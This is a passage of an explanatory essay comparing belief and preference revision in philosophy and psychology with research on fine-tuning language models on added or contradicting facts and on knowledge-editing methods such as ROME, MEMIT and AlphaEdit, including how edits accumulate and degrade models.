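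The shopper can accommodate her new preference by moving C to the top or A to the bottom, and either move reverses two of her three old comparisons. A rule of minimal change excludes the order C, B, A, which reverses all three, but it doesn't determine whether she has come to like C more or A less. Hansson therefore attaches a priority index to the new preference, specifying which alternatives should move first. In AGM, the reasoner's own entrenchment ordering settles such questions, but the shopper's old ranking doesn't settle this one, so the answer has to be supplied with the new preference.

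The reasons for changing as little as possible also differ between beliefs and preferences. Giving up a belief unnecessarily loses information. For preferences, Strohmaier and Messerli report three reasons from Grüne-Yanoff, none of which implies that the old preference was right: working out a new consistent ranking takes effort, the old preferences may have taken effort to form, and long-term plans depend on some stability.

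### Preferences that rest on beliefs

Some preferences change because beliefs do. Someone who buys fluoride toothpaste because she thinks it prevents cavities may stop preferring it if she begins to doubt that it does, even though she still prefers to have healthy teeth. Strohmaier and Messerli call her preference for the toothpaste derived, in contrast to fundamental, or basic, preferences, which don't depend on any other preference.

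A model that goes back to Richard Jeffrey makes the distinction exact. The value of an option $X$ is the average value of the ways it could turn out, weighted by their probability:

$$U(X) = \sum_{w \in X} P(w \mid X)\,u(w)$$

Here $w$ ranges over possible worlds, $P$ represents the person's beliefs and $u$ her basic preferences. Suppose that a sunny trip to Florida is worth 10 to her, a trip with a hurricane −20, and staying at home 0. With a 10 per cent chance of a hurricane, the trip is worth 7, so she goes. If the forecast rises to 50 per cent, the trip is worth −5 and she stays at home. She would also stay at home if the forecast remained at 10 per cent but she tired of beaches, so that a sunny trip was worth only 1 and the trip overall −1.1. Her choice is the same in both cases, but she would go with a 10 per cent chance of a hurricane only in the first. A preference that seems to have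 changed permanently may therefore return as soon as somebody corrects a belief.

In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that many apparent changes in taste could be explained without any change in basic preferences. People who stop wearing shoulder pads, for example, may still want social distinction, which shoulder pads no longer provide. Richard Bradley replies that the assumptions needed to keep tastes fixed can be as ad hoc as the changes in taste they replace. Strohmaier and Messerli add that heroin affects the nervous system, which is where preferences are located if they are mental states, so it would be surprising if heroin never changed basic preferences.

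Bradley also doubts that any preference is independent of belief, even one for chocolate over strawberry ice cream. Strohmaier and Messerli can accept this, because in their sense a basic preference may still respond to information. For example, a letter announcing a death might end someone's taste for parties she had enjoyed for their own sake, changing what she cares about as well as what she knows. Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, accordingly treats preference change as a judgement in which people make up their minds, not as the mechanical output of fixed desires and new facts. Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Preference change and conservatism*, objects that Bradley's model is unrealistic and ignores relevant information about which alternatives are similar and where a ranking has gaps.

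### An upgrade with the old ranking underneath

Van Benthem and Liu (2007), in *Dynamic logic of preference upgrade*, describe preference change as an operation on a ranking of possible worlds. In its drastic form, which logicians call lexicographic or radical upgrade, a person who accepts $p$ comes to rank every world where $p$ is true above every world where it is false. Within each group she keeps the old order. If $s \preceq t$ means that $t$ is at least as good as $s$, the new ranking is

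$$s \preceq' t \iff (s \models \neg p \text{ and } t \models p)\ \text{ or }\ (s \text{ and } t \text{ agree on } p \text{ and } s \preceq t)$$

where $s \models p$ means that $p$ is true in $s$. Suppose someone has four ways to spend a weekend. She cares most about seeing friends, and other things being equal she would rather stay at home. Then she accepts the command "Take a trip!"

| Rank | Before | After |
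|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home with friends | Trip with friends |
| 2 | Trip with friends | Trip alone |
| 3 | Home alone | Home with friends |
| 4 | Trip alone | Home alone |

She would now rather travel alone than see her friends at home. But if a rail strike cancels all trips, she can only spend the weekend at home, alone or with friends. The command does not distinguish between these options, so she still prefers company. She also still prefers company if the trip is certain and the only question is whether to go alone.

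The upgrade does, however, overwrite every comparison between a trip and a weekend at home. Six different rankings of the four weekends would all have produced the right-hand column, so we can't tell from that column alone which one she started with. Two further upgrades, first for staying at home and then for seeing friends, would restore the original ranking. But two upgrades would also teach that ranking to somebody who had been indifferent among all four weekends. If the test of an overlay is how few upgrades it takes to restore what was there before, she has no advantage over that person on the ranking as a whole.

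The result changes if she stores her reasons as well as the ranking they produce. *For Better or for Worse* (van Benthem, 2008) describes a system in which a person lists criteria in order of importance and compares two worlds by the first criterion on which they differ. The traveller's list was "friends, home". Liu proved that a radical upgrade changes the ranking in the same way as putting the new criterion at the front, which makes the list "trip, friends, home". "Home" now has no effect on the ranking, because the comparison is always decided by "trip" before "home" is reached. But "home" is still on the list, and deleting "trip" restores the whole original ranking in one step, so the upgrade is an overlay in the full sense. Two people with identical rankings after the upgrade can therefore differ in whether their old values are recoverable, much as Abe and Bob had the same beliefs on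 different bases.

Van Benthem and Liu think a radical upgrade is often too strong, because it lets the latest instruction override everything before it. They also define a gentler "suggestion", which removes any preference for staying at home over a trip but adds no preference of its own. Someone who was indifferent will now prefer the trip, but someone who couldn't compare the two still won't be able to.

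### Where the parallel is disputed

Radical upgrade works equally well on a ranking of worlds by plausibility, where it models a change of belief. This is a reason to take the parallel between changing values and changing beliefs seriously, though the same mathematics can describe quite different things.

One objection is that beliefs should change with the evidence because they are supposed to fit the world. A desire is about how someone wants the world to be, so a mismatch with the facts doesn't count against it. Van Benthem and Liu's logic has a formula for regret, in which a person knows that $p$ is false and still ranks some world where it is true at least as high as her own. She can do this without any error in reasoning, but she would be making one if she knew that $p$ was false and still believed it.

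Values can also conflict without contradiction. Carpentier's *Kelsen on Derogation and Normative Conflicts* examines the late work of the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, who concluded that the principle of non-contradiction doesn't apply to norms, so a conflict between two norms is not logically impossible. A person can value both honesty and kindness for years before the two conflict, for example when a friend asks what she thinks of his novel. In AGM, expansion by a contradiction makes the reasoner believe everything, but in van Benthem and Liu's system, a suggestion to travel followed by a suggestion to stay at home leaves the two options incomparable.

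When values conflict, it is unclear how to decide which should give way. A view that comes from David Hume holds that reason can criticise a basic preference only for being inconsistent with others, so a person who gives up kindness for honesty may be as consistent as one who does the reverse.

The first objection shows only that values and beliefs differ in what would *justify* a change. They could still change by similar steps, since AGM doesn't test for evidence either, and its success postulate accepts any input. Some philosophers go further and hold that preferences are a kind of belief and can be criticized in the same way as other beliefs, though others have argued that this is incompatible with standard decision theory.

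The point about conflict is stronger, but it depends on what "value" means. A person can count both honesty and kindness in favour of an answer without contradiction. But nobody can strictly prefer A to B and also B to A, all things considered. So the parallel with belief revision is close for a person's final ranking and much looser for the considerations behind it. A measured stance on immigration could be a final ranking or one of those considerations.

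When desires conflict, people sometimes have a preference about which should yield. A smoker may wish that she didn't want cigarettes, which gives her a reason to side against that desire, but she may not be able to change it by deciding to. Elijah Millgram imagines a car salesman who makes himself like the useless accessories he sells so that he can do his job well. When the dealer lays him off and offers him a car with all of them, he remembers how he came to like them and doesn't act on the preference. Millgram concludes that the preference was never genuine, because the salesman had not taken on the further commitments that come with really wanting something.

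### What people and animals keep

Psychologists can test whether an old response survives a new one. The best-known evidence comes from extinction, in which an animal that has learned to fear a signal repeatedly meets it without harm until the fear fades. In 1983 Mark Bouton and D. A. King published experiments with rats that pressed a lever for food. They paired a tone with electric shocks until the tone made the rats stop pressing, then played the tone without shocks, for some rats in the same chamber and for others in a different one. The rats that had lost their fear in the different chamber became afraid of the tone again when they returned to the original one. Debora Vansteenwegen and colleagues found a similar return of fear in people in 2005, using room lighting as the context.

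Extinguished fear can also return with the passage of time, or after a few shocks without the tone. Bouton's explanation is that during extinction the animal learns something new, "tone, no shock", and keeps the old lesson. The tone then has two meanings, and the context determines which one applies. But in 1986 Bouton reported that after extensive extinction, rats could relearn a fear *more slowly* than other rats learned it for the first time. Relearning speed alone would suggest that the old fear was gone, yet returning the rats to the old chamber can bring it back without any retraining.

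Later work suggests that extinction sometimes alters the original memory rather than only suppressing it. Jee Hyun Kim and Rick Richardson found in 2007 that a reminder shock brought back extinguished fear in rats about 23 days old but not in rats about a week younger. In 2013 Samuel Gershman and colleagues made the shocks gradually rarer instead of stopping them abruptly, and less fear returned. They argued that a sudden stop leads the animal to treat the situation as new and form a separate memory, whereas a gradual change modifies the old one. These experiments may show more about how expectations change than about how preferences do, because "the tone predicts a shock" is closer to a belief than to a value.

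Attitudes, in the psychologist's sense of liking or disliking something, are closer to values. *A Model of Dual Attitudes*, by Timothy Wilson, Samuel Lindsey and Tonya Schooler (2000), proposes that a new attitude can override an old one without replacing it. The old attitude persists as an automatic reaction, which appears when people lack the time or attention to retrieve the new one. The paper is mainly theory, based on a review of earlier studies. Aiden Gregg, Beate Seibt and Mahzarin Banaji ran a direct test in 2006. Participants learned to favour one of two imaginary groups, and the experimenters then tried to reverse the preference. Participants' stated preferences changed readily, but their automatic preferences, which the experimenters inferred from how quickly participants sorted words, were much harder to reverse.

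However, a gap between two measures doesn't prove that people store two attitudes. Russell Fazio and Michael Olson argued in 2003 that people may have a single attitude, which a fast test measures directly but which they can correct or disguise when they have time to think.

Automatic reactions can sometimes be reversed, too. In 2015 Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson had participants read about a man who broke into his neighbours' houses and took precious things. Participants disliked him, even on a measure of automatic reactions. Then they learned that the houses had been on fire and that the precious things were children, and their automatic reaction turned positive. Gregg and colleagues had tried to reverse a preference by supplying contrary information about the groups, whereas Mann and Ferguson removed the reason for the dislike by changing what the original evidence meant.

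## What happens when fine-tuning adds a fact and when it contradicts one

Contradicting a fact could damage the model's other knowledge more than adding one would, even though a gradient step includes no check for contradictions, because training has to change the model more. A toy memory gives a rough idea of how much more damage to expect.

### A memory made of one matrix

Suppose a memory is nothing but a matrix $W$. Every subject has a vector $k$, called its key, and the memory answers a question about the subject by computing $Wk$. To make it return a chosen value $v^*$ for a key of length 1, we add a correction to the matrix:

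$$W' = W + (v^* - Wk)k^\top$$

Because $k^\top k = 1$, the corrected memory returns exactly $v^*$ for $k$. But the answer for any other key $k'$ shifts too, by

$$W'k' - Wk' = (v^* - Wk)(k \cdot k')$$

The update's effect on the other fact equals the error that the update corrects, multiplied by the overlap between the two keys. If the keys are at right angles, the overlap is zero and the other fact does not change.

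If every vector has length 1 and the overlap is 0.1, adding a new fact shifts the other answer by 0.10, because the memory starts out returning nothing and the error is $v^*$ itself. For a contradicted fact, the memory starts out returning an old value $v$. If $v$ and $v^*$ are at right angles, the error has length $\sqrt{2}$ and the shift is about 0.14. The shift is largest, at 0.20, when the two values point in opposite directions.

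The gradient of the loss with respect to the next-token scores gives nearly the same ratio. If a model puts 99 per cent of its probability on the old answer, an example with a different answer produces a gradient of length $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.99^2}$, or about 1.41. If the model instead spreads its probability evenly over a thousand possible answers, the length is about 1.00. So if conflict were the only difference, a contradiction should disturb other facts about 40 per cent more than an addition does.

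### Ten contradictions or a thousand

Clemente and colleagues, who made up the example of Sylvan Myrthil and his mother tongue, compared the two kinds of update directly and found a far larger difference. They used three old models: GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the largest, with 6 billion weights. They trained each model on 2,000 short facts, then on 1,000 more that conflicted with nothing. To test contradiction, they then trained the model on statements that contradicted those 1,000. After each update, they checked how many of the original 2,000 facts, all unrelated to the update, the model could still complete.

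Adding facts did little harm to the old ones. GPT-2 small retained about 93 per cent of them after ordinary fine-tuning. Clemente and colleagues also tried training only some of the model's neurons, chosen in five ways. "Stubborn" neurons are those that earlier training used heavily, and "plastic" neurons are those it rarely used. "Candidate" neurons have the largest gradients on the new facts, and "specific" neurons are candidates that aren't stubborn. The fifth group was chosen at random for comparison. Training only plastic neurons preserved more than 98 per cent of the old facts, but learning the new ones took more neurons.

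Fine-tuning on contradicting facts badly damaged the model's knowledge of old, unrelated facts, whichever neurons the researchers trained. The table gives results for GPT-2 small. Each run trained 8,000 neurons unless it trained all of them. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of old, unrelated facts the model kept, and the second is the percentage of contradicting facts it learned.

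| Neurons trained | 10 contradictions | 100 contradictions | 1,000 contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11 / 100 | 24 / 100 | 18 / 99 |
| Stubborn | 62 / 97 | 53 / 94 | 20 / 100 |
| Candidate | 60 / 99 | 54 / 97 | 20 / 100 |
| Specific | 64 / 96 | 53 / 76 | 24 / 99 |
| Plastic | 91 / 2 | 43 / 6 | 22 / 28 |
| Random | 83 / 38 | 51 / 19 | 16 / 78 |

Restricting updates to plastic neurons preserved the old facts only in the run where the model learned almost nothing. Neither ROME nor MEMIT, two methods designed for editing facts, managed to teach the model new facts while preserving the old ones. The larger models also lost much of their old knowledge, and GPT-2 XL lost it even in runs where it failed to learn the contradictory facts.

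Clemente and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's activations and gradients whether a fact was familiar, novel or contradictory. The best one was right 94.7 per cent of the time on a pretrained model and 99.5 per cent on a fine-tuned one. A developer could use such a classifier to detect conflicts before training on a claim. But the task may be easier than it sounds, because the invented facts mention places such as "the Floating Academia of Zephyria", and a classifier might succeed by recognising unusual names.

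### Why contradiction may not be the whole cause

A 40 per cent larger disturbance can't easily explain why GPT-2 small's retention fell from 93 per cent to 18 per cent. Suppose the disturbances follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the model loses a fact when the disturbance exceeds a fixed margin. If the model keeps 93 per cent of facts, the margin is about 1.48 standard deviations. When the disturbances are 40 per cent larger, the same margin is only about 1.04 standard deviations, but the model still keeps 85 per cent of facts. Under these assumptions, no disturbance, however large, would take retention below 50 per cent, so something else must have happened to the model.

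One possible explanation is the amount of training, since the contradictions took about twice as many epochs (passes through the examples) to learn as the additions. The toy memory fixes any fact in a single correction, but a language model takes many small steps, and it has further to go when the right answer starts out less probable. The natural measure of this distance is the change in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Raising an answer's probability from one in a thousand to 99 per cent increases its log-odds by 11.5, while raising it from one in a million increases them by 18.4. A model that has just been trained to near certainty on a fact will give any contradiction of that fact a very low probability. Longer training is therefore partly a consequence of contradiction, but it also does damage of its own, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of contradiction from that of longer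 training.

The table gives another reason to doubt that the contradictions themselves caused the damage. When all neurons were trained, ten contradictions did as much damage as a thousand, though a hundred times as many should have done far more if contradiction were the cause. Training a small model on ten sentences until it gets them all right may be harmful regardless of their content. The obvious control would be to train on ten invented facts for just as long, but Clemente and colleagues only describe adding facts in batches of 1,000.

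The model had learned the contradicted facts only a short time before, from single sentences in a fixed format. A fact from pretraining, such as the normal oven temperature for a cake, appears in thousands of different texts and supports many other things the model knows. Contradicting it could damage the rest of the model's knowledge either more or less than contradicting a freshly memorised sentence, and we can't tell which from this experiment. The experiment does show that these models, trained in this way, could take in a thousand compatible facts with little damage to their other knowledge, and couldn't do the same with contradictions.

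### Additions can be costly too

The contrast looks less sharp beside other experiments, in which new facts alone did serious damage. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-M on simple questions, such as who founded a magazine or where a town is. Hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact, and the researchers focused on false answers to questions the model could answer before fine-tuning.

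They first tested what the model already knew. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time recording its most likely answer and 16 random samples. A fact counted as "HighlyKnown" if the most likely answer was always right, and as "Unknown" if no answer ever was. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate development questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and including them made almost no difference. After 50 epochs it had learned them all, but had become less accurate on other facts.

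A linear formula describes the damage well:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

where $|D|$ is the number of training examples and the two $N$s count the known and unknown ones that the model has learned so far. Every unknown fact learned costs about as much accuracy as a known one adds. In the extreme case, where the training set contained nothing but unknown facts, accuracy on HighlyKnown questions was 95.6 per cent at the early stopping point and 55.8 per cent after 50 epochs. That is about as bad as some of the contradiction results for GPT-2 small.

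Not all of these unknown facts were additions. When Gekhman and colleagues asked where Benedict is, the model's answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, while the expected answer was Hubbard County. A model whose answers vary this much has no belief to revise. But a fact would also be classed as Unknown if the model gave the same wrong answer every time, and teaching it the right answer would then be a revision. The results don't show how many of the Unknown facts were of each kind.

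Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, avoided this problem by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They used further pretraining to teach a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the facts about 2,000 of them. They set aside 1,000 of those people for testing and used the other 1,000 as familiar material for fine-tuning. The remaining 1,000 people were new to the model. It had no earlier beliefs about them to revise, so every fact about them was close to a pure addition.

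When all the fine-tuning questions about one attribute, such as majors, concerned new people, accuracy on that attribute for the test people fell by 56 per cent. Accuracy fell by only 1 per cent on the other three attributes, where the fine-tuning questions still concerned familiar people, and by 9 per cent on questions about the real world. The damage depended most on whether an attribute still had some familiar examples. A small number of new facts did more damage alone than alongside familiar facts about the same attribute.

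Dang and colleagues traced the damage to attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on particular earlier words when it produces the next one. After learning about new people, the model attended less to the person's name in a question and so relied more on the surrounding words. When asked what somebody studied, it then tends to name a major whether or not it is that person's. The disturbance also spread to other tasks with similar wording, and the version of the paper published in 2026 repeats this finding.

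They could also undo most of this loss by training the model on new facts first and a small set of familiar ones at the end. When familiar facts made up 5 per cent of the data, the model recovered much of what it had lost, and at 20 per cent it came close to a model trained only on familiar facts. None of the people in the test appeared in this fine-tuning, so the familiar examples can't have retaught the model their majors. The model must have kept those facts while failing to retrieve them. The final examples even improved its answers about an attribute they didn't cover. Judged by how little training it takes to restore the old behaviour, the wrong answers were an overlay, even though the new facts didn't contradict the old ones.

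After learning a new text, a model may also produce that text's key word in unrelated contexts. *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) calls this priming and studies it with 1,320 varied texts. The key word's probability before training predicted how much priming would occur, with less probable words spreading further. That probability is a matter of degree, and it can be low because a claim contradicts the model's beliefs or merely because the claim is strange. This fits the log-odds argument better than it does a sharp line between adding and revising.

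### Which old facts suffer

In the toy memory, a shift depends on the error and on the overlap between keys. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately and found that the overlap mattered much more. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the countries of up to a million invented places. In one case, the names were assembled from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and in the other they were random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. Its accuracy on real places it had known fell by 39 percentage points with a million place-like names, but by no more than 4 with a million identifiers.

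They then gradually made the names less like place names and trained the model on 10,000 facts about each kind of name. Before any fine-tuning, they used cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1) to measure how closely the model's internal representation of each kind of name resembled its representations of real cities.

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
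|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Mixed name, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Mixed name, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Mixed name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Changing the answers made hardly any difference. Whether the new places lay in real countries, invented countries or countries with random labels, the loss after a million facts was 38 to 41 points for place-like names and 4 for identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a linear memory of the same form as the toy one. By their estimate, how safe an old fact is from being forgotten depends on a single ratio, and the fact is safer the larger the ratio is:

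$$R = \frac{m}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{d}{S}}$$

Here $m$ is the margin by which the right answer outscores the next-best answer before training, $S$ is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old fact's key and the keys of all the new facts, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $d$ is the number of dimensions. Forgetting is more likely when there are more new facts or when they are more similar to the old one, and less likely when the margin is wider.

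In this account, a contradiction would act through the answer, which made little difference in the experiment. But all the places were new to the model, so the experiment never tested a deliberate contradiction. Key overlap also can't explain the results of Clemente and colleagues. Their contradictions had the same subjects as the earlier additions, so both should have started with about the same overlap with the 2,000 old facts.

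The identifiers also complicate the explanation based on attention. Questions about Loc_fcfb46ee had the same wording as questions about Bergadena, so if learning new facts simply taught the model to rely on the wording, training on either should have done similar damage. The two findings are compatible if familiar examples protect a model. Kaplan and colleagues kept familiar facts in the training mix, and Dang and colleagues found the worst damage when the training data had none.

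The margin in the formula resembles entrenchment, and the model lost its less secure facts more readily. In a smaller experiment with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, accuracy fell by about 13 points on facts the model had known reliably and by 21 points on those it had known only under some prompts. In AGM, too, the least entrenched beliefs go first, but only if they help to imply something the reasoner has to give up. The model, however, lost facts about real places because it had learned about other places, which gave it no reason to drop them. Even fine-tuning on only familiar facts hurt the model's weakest knowledge, cutting accuracy from about 15 per cent to 5 per cent or less on questions it had only occasionally got right.

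Kaplan and colleagues also prevented most of the forgetting with a method called self-distillation. They trained the model briefly on familiar facts and froze a copy. Then, while teaching the model new facts, they penalised it for giving different probabilities from the copy's. Accuracy on reliably known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model still learned 93 per cent of the new facts. Penalising changes to the weights worked much less well. Training only the attention layers preserved the old facts and taught the model the question format, but the model learned only 1 per cent of the new facts.

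### Ordinary post-training

Most of these experiments are harsher than ordinary post-training because they drill a model on isolated facts for many epochs. Ordinary post-training makes fewer passes over varied material, much of it already familiar to the model. Kaplan and colleagues came closer to normal practice by fine-tuning the same small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses. Accuracy on facts the model had known rose from 82 per cent to a peak of 87 after three epochs, then fell to just under 80 after five. The test had only 229 questions, so the net drop of less than 3 points from the start amounts to about six questions.

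Harmon and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted the questions that models answered correctly before post-training and wrongly afterwards, so that gains on other questions couldn't hide the losses. They found fairly little forgetting in ordinary post-training. This is compatible with the laboratory results, since Gekhman and colleagues also found almost no harm when training stopped early. It suggests that severe interference depends on conditions that developers can usually avoid.

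Clemente and colleagues ask whether updating a system's values or ethical principles would cause the same damage they found, but they don't answer the question. The log-odds argument gives some reason to expect less damage. Raising the share of a model's answers that support immigration from 30 to 60 per cent changes the log-odds by only 1.25, because the model already gave the new answer fairly often. But overlap could increase the damage, since a question about immigration has more in common with other moral and political questions than Loc_fcfb46ee has with Milan. Training one stance might therefore shift several others that the training examples never mention.

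## Editing a single belief and testing whether the edit holds

Fine-tuning on a contradicting fact changes whatever weights the gradient reaches. Knowledge editing instead computes a change to a few chosen weights, intended to replace one fact and leave the rest of the model unaffected. The best-known methods treat part of the model as a matrix memory, much like the toy one above, and write facts into it with nearly the same formula.

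### Writing one fact into one layer

Each layer of a language model contains an attention step followed by a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position in the text separately. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the MLPs in the middle layers store facts. In this account, an MLP's first weight matrix turns a subject like "Space Needle" into a key, and the second uses the key to retrieve facts about that subject. The paper's editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes the second matrix.

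They chose the layer by running the model three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". After a normal run, they added noise to the words of the subject, so that the model tended to lose the answer. Then they kept the noise but restored a single internal state, at one word and one layer, to its value from the normal run. The state's indirect effect is the probability of the right answer that this brings back:

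$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{noise, one state restored}}(o) - P_{\text{noise}}(o)$$

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the MLPs' contribution peaked at 6.6 points and attention's at 1.6.

Suppose we want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME puts the subject after a set of short random texts and averages the resulting keys into one key, $k_*$. It then searches by gradient descent for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it stands in for the MLP's output. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the thing in Paris is still a tower. Finally, ROME changes the matrix $W$:

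$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys that the layer normally meets, estimated from Wikipedia text. If $C$ were the identity matrix and the key had length 1, this would be exactly the toy memory's correction. In general, the answer for any other key $k'$ shifts by

$$\hat{W}k' - Wk' = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k'}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

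That is still an error multiplied by an overlap, but $C^{-1}$ gives less weight to the directions that many ordinary keys share, so the edit disturbs common knowledge less.

According to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), ROME edits a preset layer, chosen from averaged traces, rather than searching for where each fact is stored. The default in GPT-J is layer 6. The edit is also easy to spot because it is the product of one column and one row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how someone who examines the weights can use this form to identify the edited layer.

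ROME skips retraction, the first step of the Levi identity. What the model has stored about Seattle's skyline does not change unless its keys happen to overlap with the edited key.

### From one fact to thousands

ROME writes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which writes thousands together. It picks the change that minimises the total squared error over the old facts and the new ones:

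$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the new facts, and $R$ is the difference between the values we want and the values the matrix now returns. $C_0$ serves the same purpose as $C$, but is multiplied by a constant that sets how much weight the old facts get. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J) so that no single matrix has to change much.

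After MEMIT wrote 10,000 real facts into GPT-J, the model answered 96.7 per cent of them correctly, and 89.7 per cent when the questions were reworded. Its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6 per cent, compared with 27.0 per cent before the edits. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, accuracy was 21.0 per cent on the edited facts and 0.9 per cent on unrelated ones. Plain fine-tuning reached 69.6 per cent on the edited facts. The unedited model already knew about a quarter of these facts, so the test provides little evidence about revision in particular. MEMIT has one consistency rule, which forbids requests from giving different answers for the same subject and relation. The rule does not check requests against the model's existing beliefs.

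Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to guarantee that old facts survive. They take the keys $K_0$ of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and build a matrix $P$ that projects any change onto directions those keys don't use. Then $\Delta P K_0 = 0$, and so

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

Every sampled fact keeps its old value however large the edit is. In the toy memory, this amounts to forcing the overlap to zero before writing anything. With $K_p$ for the keys of facts edited earlier, the full solution is

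$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

After AlphaEdit made 2,000 deliberately false edits to Llama 3 8B, the model preferred the new answer to the old one in 98.9 per cent of cases, compared with 65.7 per cent for MEMIT. But the model's score on closely related facts, which AlphaEdit should have left unchanged, fell from 89.5 to 67.9 per cent. This drop is consistent with the theorem, which covers the sampled keys but not related facts outside the sample. Even for the sampled keys, the guarantee is approximate, because AlphaEdit treats any direction they use very little as unused.

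Some other editors leave the old weights unchanged. Meng and colleagues mention SERAC, which sends questions about edited facts through a separate set of parameters and which its developers had scaled to 75 edits. GRACE and WISE also keep edits in a side memory. These systems are designed as overlays, so the old fact stays fully intact. Even with the side memory in place, the model gives the old answer whenever the system fails to match a question to the edit.

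### Collapse after many edits

Errors from editing add up. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) edited GPT-J one fact after another with ROME and MEMIT. With both methods, scores on neighbouring facts declined steadily and the model forgot earlier edits, though it forgot almost three times as many with ROME as with MEMIT.

AlphaEdit keeps working for more edits, but not indefinitely. Its developers tested it on up to 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced the main scores and then continued to 10,000. The table shows the percentage of edits for which the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

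| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

At 5,000 edits all four models score close to 50 per cent, about what they would get by choosing between the two answers at random. The models seem to have lost the new facts without regaining the old ones, because the scores would have moved back towards the first column if the models had reverted to the old facts. GPT-J's recovery is odd, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether it is real or an artefact.

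Other abilities declined too. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its score on a test of whether it refuses the right requests held until roughly 5,000 edits and then fell sharply, although none of the edits concerned refusals. AlphaEdit barely worked on two newer models. For Phi-3 the share of successful edits went from 46 to 49 per cent, and for Gemma 2 it reached only 45 per cent. Both models have internal designs that seem to break its assumptions.

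A more basic problem was that after 2,000 edits, the edited models often wrote incoherent text, even though their headline scores looked excellent. This was partly due to a faulty text-generation function in the original code, but replacing it fixed only the unedited models. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't establish whether the remaining incoherence came from another bug or from the editing itself. The usual scores didn't reflect this problem because they compare the probabilities of two answers, and a model can rank "Paris" above "Seattle" while being unable to finish a sentence about either.

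### Why editing inherits the problems of belief revision

Better engineering might fix the collapse, but it wouldn't settle what a *successful* edit should do to the model's other beliefs. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) points out that model editing shares a task with belief revision theory, which is to accept a new fact while keeping the rest consistent. The paper lists twelve problems that come with this task, and five of them matter most here.

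One problem is that an edit can leave many possible worlds open. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian or both something else, so the edit doesn't determine what the model should answer about Obama's nationality. The black swan example has the same problem, and so do ordinary edits. If we edit a model to believe that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, we still don't know where it should say the prime minister lives.

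Edits also come without context. "The Space Needle is in London" has no source, date or supporting evidence. Someone who heard it would want to know whether somebody had moved the tower or she had been wrong all along, and would change different beliefs in each case. She might also reject the claim. Hase and colleagues note that we sometimes want models to resist an update, such as when a user tells them falsehoods, and that tests of editing don't separate these cases from those where a model should accept the update.

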